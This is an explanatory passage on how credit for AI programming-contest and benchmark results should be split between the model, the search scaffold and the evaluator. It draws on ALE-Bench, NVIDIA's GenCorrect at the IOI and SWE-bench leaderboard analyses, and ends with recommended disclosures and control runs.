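The model, search and evaluator can be added in six orders. In four of them, the model comes before the search, the evaluator or both, so the loop isn't yet working and the model adds 72 points. In the other two, the model comes last and adds 303. Its average is (4 × 72 + 2 × 303)/6 = 149 points, and the search and the evaluator get 301 each. Splitting the scaffold into search and evaluator has lowered the model's credit from 187.5 to 149, although no result has changed. When components depend on each other like this,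 a team that divides its scaffold into ten parts will find a smaller share for the model than a team that treats the scaffold as one.

"Search" still covers two things here, making more attempts and learning from the feedback on earlier ones. GPT-4.1 mini's four-hour runs cost more than 200 times as much per problem as its one-shot runs. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to let the model write the same number of programs independently and submit the best. If that reached a performance of 1,100, then 331 points of the loop's 448-point gain would come from making more attempts and 117 from building on feedback. Imajuku and colleagues didn't run that version, but Gideoni and colleagues found that simple baselines of this kind can match more elaborate searches on other tasks.

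### A missing result at the informatics olympiad

Many reports give only three of the four results. An example comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It isn't an optimization contest, because nearly all its problems have exact solutions. One exception is the second problem of 2025, which requires a heuristic algorithm, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Each problem also has subtasks that earn partial credit, so a program that handles only small inputs still scores some points. The 2025 contest had six problems worth 100 points each, and entrants could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

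Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe how they trained NVIDIA models for this contest and built a loop called GenCorrect. For each problem, the loop works in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. The software groups similar programs together and picks ten different ones, without seeing any scores.
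3. It submits those ten and receives their scores on each subtask.
4. It puts the best subtask scores so far and several earlier programs into the next prompt.

On the 2025 problems, the smaller model scored 130 points before training, 291 after training, and 468 when the trained model was run with GenCorrect. The gold medal threshold was 438.3. Adding training first and GenCorrect second credits 161 points to training and 177 to the loop. The reverse order could give a different split, but calculating it requires a score for the untrained model with GenCorrect, which the paper doesn't give. The table shows how much the split depends on that score.

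| If the untrained model with GenCorrect had scored | Credit to training | Credit to GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 130, no better than alone | 249.5 | 88.5 |
| 272 | 178.5 | 159.5 |
| 400 | 114.5 | 223.5 |

One reason to suspect a low score is that the training data included examples of a stronger model improving an earlier solution, which is what GenCorrect requires. Training on them may have made the loop more useful. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote all 1.2 million worked solutions in the training data, so some of the credit for training belongs to it.

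The paper does report all four results for a simpler search, in which the model writes 200 programs independently and keeps the best score on each subtask. This search raised the untrained model's score from 130 to 272 and the trained model's from 291 to 461. Averaging the gains over both orders, training first and extra attempts first, attributes 175 points to training and 156 to the extra attempts. This is the best available estimate of the split, though for a different search.

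Results are also available for all four combinations of two training stages, learning from the worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Learning from the worked solutions added about 150 points without reinforcement learning and 143 with it. Reinforcement learning added about 19 points without the worked solutions and 12 with them. Each stage's gain hardly depends on the other stage, so the order in which they are counted makes little difference to their shares of the credit, and those shares are much more meaningful than the shares for a model and a loop.

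The IOI results also give a rare direct measure of the evaluator's contribution. The trained model reached 461 points with 200 programs and a score for every one. In GenCorrect's first round, it also wrote up to 200 programs, but the software could submit only ten, and the result was 361. Scoring every program therefore added about 100 points with the same model and a similar number of programs. Feedback over the next four rounds made up that difference within the limit of 50 submissions.

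### Leaderboards with mostly empty tables

Public leaderboards have many more models and scaffolds, but most of the combinations are missing. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The runs used 111 models, 93 of which appear with only one scaffold. When one of those 93 does well, the data aren't enough to tell whether the model or the scaffold was responsible.

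Bulut used a statistical model in which

log(p/(1 − p)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty,

where p is the chance that a run solves a task. The pair term covers anything that the model and scaffold don't explain separately, such as a scaffold that suits one company's models. Across all 166 runs, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairs for 9%. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. The larger scaffold share in the full data is probably an artefact of the empty cells.

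On the smaller set, a model one standard deviation better than average raises a 50% chance of solving a task to about 91%. A scaffold that far above average raises it to about 72%, and an unusually good pairing of model and scaffold raises it to 64%. The uncertainty is large because the set has only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has fewer missing model-scaffold combinations and gave a similar result, in which the model's share was 88%.

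These figures come from a different comparison than the one in *ALE-Bench*, where the loop got 75% of the credit, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Bulut's runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, so they include models of very different ability, whereas GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini came out in the same month. Every run on the leaderboard also has some kind of scaffold, so the scaffold share measures how much scaffolds differ from each other, while the *ALE-Bench* figure measures the difference a loop makes.

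The scaffold's share of the credit also depends on the formula. Variance shares use squared differences, which makes the largest effect look larger. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness share that adds the scaffold's own variance to the variance from its combination with the model. For the first four *ALE-Bench* results, this gives the loop 90%, compared with 75% from the Shapley value. A percentage for the scaffold's contribution means little unless its source states the formula and the alternatives it compared.

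Empty cells can sometimes be estimated. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut predicted the success rates of held-out runs with an average error of 4.1 percentage points when both the model and the scaffold had appeared in other runs, and 10.9 points when only one of them had. Estimates are harder still for a contest winner that uses an unreleased model in a private scaffold, because outsiders have no other runs of either one.

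### What should count as the AI's achievement

People who agree on every number can still disagree about what the AI achieved. Some think dividing the credit is artificial, because the whole system competes and no part could have produced the result alone. Frieder (2026) argues along these lines in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, about an entry in a contest of abstract puzzles and games. The entry had to run a 176-billion-parameter model on a few graphics processors, and Frieder attributes its high ranking to many complementary choices in design and training.

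NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IOI supports this view. Before the contest, the researchers compressed their larger model, which cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write text 3.7 times as fast. A test of the model alone would have led them to reject the change, but in the loop the faster model could write more programs in the time allowed. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600 in an unofficial run during the contest, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

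Companies that use AI, and people who misuse it, also care about what the whole system can do, but they don't necessarily get the same system. Anyone can subscribe to the coding agent that won ISUCON2026, but the subscription doesn't include the harness that kawasy spent more than three months developing. Crediting the whole system is the right way to describe who won, though it can mislead readers about what others can do with the same model.

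The opposite view is that only what the model does unaided counts, because the model carries over from one task to the next, while contest scaffolds often suit only contests. But "unaided" is hard to define. Even the one-shot setting in *ALE-Bench* gave models error messages and a chance to fix their programs. Judging by the costs, GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly two responses per problem and o4-mini only slightly more than one, so this help probably went mostly to the weaker model and narrowed the gap between them. o4-mini also reasons at length before it replies and can consider and reject several approaches in a single response, which a strict rule against trial and error would also have to forbid.

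Outside contests, an unaided test suits situations where someone gets one answer and can't check it before acting, such as a quick question about a medicine. It is a poor test for programming because coding agents now routinely run and correct their own code.

A third argument is that human contestants also use scorers, libraries, published algorithms and trial runs, so taking these away from the AI would make the comparison unfair. OpenAI makes this argument in a statement quoted in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*, saying that the AtCoder final tests whether its models can improve solutions through trial and error "just like a human would".

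This is a good argument for giving people and AI the same access to the evaluator, but not for ignoring how much each uses it. ALE-Agent, for example, tests far more programs than a person could. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 graphics processors at the 2026 IOI, and Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits but without equal resources. Someone deciding whether to hire a person or use an AI system would want to know the cost of both, including tools.

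People also choose and adapt their own tools, whereas NVIDIA's researchers designed GenCorrect for the model. This difference is shrinking. According to laiso, kawasy's agent wrote new debugging code as needed during ISUCON2026 instead of relying on scripts prepared in advance. The case for crediting the model with the result is stronger when its agent builds a tool during the contest.

All three views are easier to apply to a specific claim. A part of the system should count towards a claim if it will also be present in the situation the claim describes. If the claim is that a company can use a model to plan its deliveries, the evaluator counts, because the company can calculate the length of a route. Hints from an expert count only if the company has such an expert or the product includes the hints. If the claim is that a new model is better than the last one, the two models should use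 the same scaffold.

### How scaffolds and scorers affect capability claims

A weak scaffold can make a model look much less capable than it is. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 625 on *ALE-Bench* in OpenHands and 1,217 in the plain loop. Among human entrants, the first score would rank in the bottom 4% and the second roughly in the middle. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives a similar example from SWE-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the issues with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. The survey also finds that complicated scaffolds weren't reliably better, so a scaffold with more features can still lead to underestimating a model.

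This matters most when developers test whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If the success rates on those tasks matched the two SWE-bench rates, the company would add safeguards after testing with one scaffold but not with the other. The relevant scaffold is the best one a determined attacker could build or obtain, run on the attacker's budget. Attackers who can get the model's weights could also retrain the model on the task during the search, as TTT-Discover does. A low score from one general-purpose scaffold is therefore weak evidence of safety.

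Reporting the best result from several scaffolds introduces selection bias, which a rerun on fresh tasks can correct. In a safety test, though, slightly overestimating a model is usually less harmful than missing a dangerous ability.

Contest results can also mislead in the other direction, because every entrant has a fast and reliable scorer. In the three-part calculation, o4-mini falls from 1,520 to 841 without the evaluator. That drop follows from an assumption, but the GenCorrect results suggest that the quality of feedback matters. On the IOI problems, where the loop received partial scores, the smaller model improved from 361 to 468 points over five rounds. On problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where a program either passes or fails, it went from 8.6 to 9.4 problems solved out of 12 and began to level off after the third round. Ficek and colleagues suggest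 that pass-or-fail feedback provides less information. Having fewer problems left to solve may also have limited the improvement.

Many kinds of work provide even less feedback. A team designing a product may wait months to learn whether customers want it, and a historian may never get a score. A contest win provides little evidence of how well a model would do such work, because a loop can't keep the best of 1,000 attempts if nobody can tell which one is best. In TasteVal, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the models' efficiency, though on only four tasks.

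### What to disclose and which controls to run

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report gains from scaffolds but rarely measure how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Its framework, Corral, varies the two independently on a fixed set of tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) adds that an evaluation of one component should state what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

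The names of the model and scaffold are not enough to identify a system. Bulut found that repeated runs with the same names differed by more than measurement error could explain. The likely reasons include different scaffold versions, prompts and numbers of attempts, none of which the leaderboard records in a standard form.

Publishing results for each problem makes errors easier to find. Two of the runs Bulut downloaded had files that contradicted their reported scores, and one of them marked every task as unsolved. Including these runs would have increased the variance of the pair term more than fivefold. The published results also need to include the scores. Stanford's AIMS Lab hosts a public dataset of *ALE-Bench* results for 102 models at five refinement budgets, but it records only whether each program ran correctly, not how good its solution was. By that measure, o4-mini succeeds 98%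 of the time and the much newer Claude Fable 5 only 96%.

Single attempts also need repeating. In the single-attempt setting of its *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), Sakana AI now requests 15 programs and uses the one with the median score on 50 inputs. Using the median removes much of the luck without turning the test into a search, whereas taking the best of the 15 would raise the expected score by 1.7 standard deviations.

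Repeated runs also show whether a late change to the system helped. For the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA's researchers made several changes, such as having the system write 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200. The live run with these changes scored 535.4, and five later runs without them averaged 521.7. But those five ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the 13.7-point difference could easily be chance.

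Finally, testing at one budget is rarely enough to rank models. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of machine-learning research from Bespoke Labs, tracks agents for 24 hours, and the ranking of the models depends on when the measurement stops. Likewise, in GenCorrect, NVIDIA's smaller model led the larger one by 17 points after one round but trailed it by 34 after five. A graph of score against budget would show such a reversal, which can't be seen from a single final score.

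A report on a contest result should disclose:

- the exact model, and any training on the contest's problems before or during the run
- the scaffold version, prompts, hints and tools, and who wrote them
- what feedback the evaluator gave, how often the system used it, and whether the final scoring used fresh inputs
- model calls, money, processor time and hours, with the same figures for human entrants where possible
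- any human help during the run, and the number of practice runs before it
- the score for every problem and every run

It should also include these controls:

- the same model with one attempt, and with independent attempts on the full budget
- an older model in the new scaffold, and both models in a simple one
- the same system with less feedback from the evaluator
- repeated runs at several budgets, with the final programs tested on fresh inputs
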